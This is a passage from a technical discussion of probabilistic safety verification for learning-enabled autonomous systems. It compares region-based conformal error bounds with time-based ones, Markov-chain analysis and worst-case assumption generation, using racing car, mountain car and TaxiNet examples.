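| racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| racing car | time step | 2.47 m² | 196 hours | 94.6% |

The mountain car starts at rest near the valley floor, so this is the hard case that the two starts reported by Peper and colleagues avoided. Its images are also blurred, although the network trained on sharp ones. Regions made the sets 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than those of the time-based method. (An earlier paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), introduced the idea on the same benchmark.)

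The racing car steers round a corner using laser scans, and most of its large errors occur near that corner. Using the region-based method, Geng and colleagues showed that, with at least 95% probability, the car stays at least about 21 centimetres from every wall for 50 control steps, or five seconds. The time-based method gave 20 centimetres. Ten of the twelve region-based solutions for the car had slightly larger sets than the best time-based one, so the claim that the region-based sets are significantly smaller on both systems is hard to defend for the car. Merging more branches saved more time than the choice of method did. With at most 100 branches per step instead of 300, the proven distance was the same and the computation took 109 hours. With at most 25, it took 49 hours, but the proven distance fell to 9 centimetres.

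An engineer can get a safety percentage from such data much more easily by counting crashes, since the recorded runs are runs of the complete system. If none of the 2,000 test runs had hit a wall, the crash probability would be below 0.15% at 95% confidence, a far stronger statement than "at most 5%". But the proof also covers sequences of errors that never occurred in the recorded runs. If the laser gets worse but its errors stay within the limits, the proof still holds.

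### One example, both ways

Suppose a vehicle takes 30 images, and the error in each estimate has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit for which the engineer has proved safety. By the union bound, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit is at most 30 × 1% = 30%, so the proof guarantees only that a run is safe with probability at least 70%. Assuming the errors are independent would raise this only to 74%. Most of the gap between the guarantee and 100% comes from counting every error above the limit as a crash.

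Real control loops often recover. Suppose the vehicle fails only after two bad estimates in a row, because a single one pushes it off course and the next good one brings it back. The failure probability then depends heavily on what the engineer assumes:

| What causes a failure | How bad estimates are related | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| possibly a single bad estimate | in any way | at most 30% |
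| two in a row | in any way | at most 15% |
| two in a row | independent | 0.3% |
| two in a row | half of them are followed by another | 7% |

A Markov chain with an ordinary error table would give the 0.3% risk. If bad estimates persist as in the last row, the true risk is about 25 times higher. The 30% bound is crude, but it is valid in every row.

The second row shows that an engineer can account for recovery from bad estimates without assuming that errors are independent. A run contains 0.3 bad estimates on average and a failure requires at least two, so at most 15% of runs can fail. TaxiNet's weakest assumption also accounts for recovery, since it permits any single misreading when the aircraft is centred and straight.

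Calibrating on whole runs, as Geng and colleagues do, avoids the factor of 30. If all the errors in a run stay within some larger limit with 99% probability, and the proof holds for that limit, then 99% of runs are safe. However, the verifier must allow for the larger error at every step, which may make the proof fail.

Verification with an error bound would certainly fail for TaxiNet. An aircraft that is right of the line and pointing right gets a fatal pair of readings 26% of the time, so any bound that covers 95% of runs reaching that state has to allow a fatal pair. The verifier would report "unsafe" with or without the neuron-value guard, whereas analysis with the Markov chain showed that the guard makes the aircraft safer. A distribution is therefore more useful while a network is still poor and engineers need to compare versions.

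Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* calls the Markov chain an average-case analysis and assumption generation a worst-case one. The Markov chain estimates how often the aircraft fails when errors occur at the measured rates. Assumption generation determines which errors the aircraft can survive, and its result doesn't depend on the error rates.

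Estimating how likely the network is to stay within its limits still requires data. Conformal limits and error tables both require the true state for every recorded image, and both have trouble with rare errors and can fail when the surroundings change. A cause that affects one run in 2,000, such as an unusual reflection, has a 47% chance of being absent from 1,500 recorded runs. A 95% conformal guarantee still holds in that case, because it allows one run in 20 to exceed the limits. To reduce that allowance to one run in 1,000 with seven equal regions, an engineer would need at least 6,999 recorded runs.
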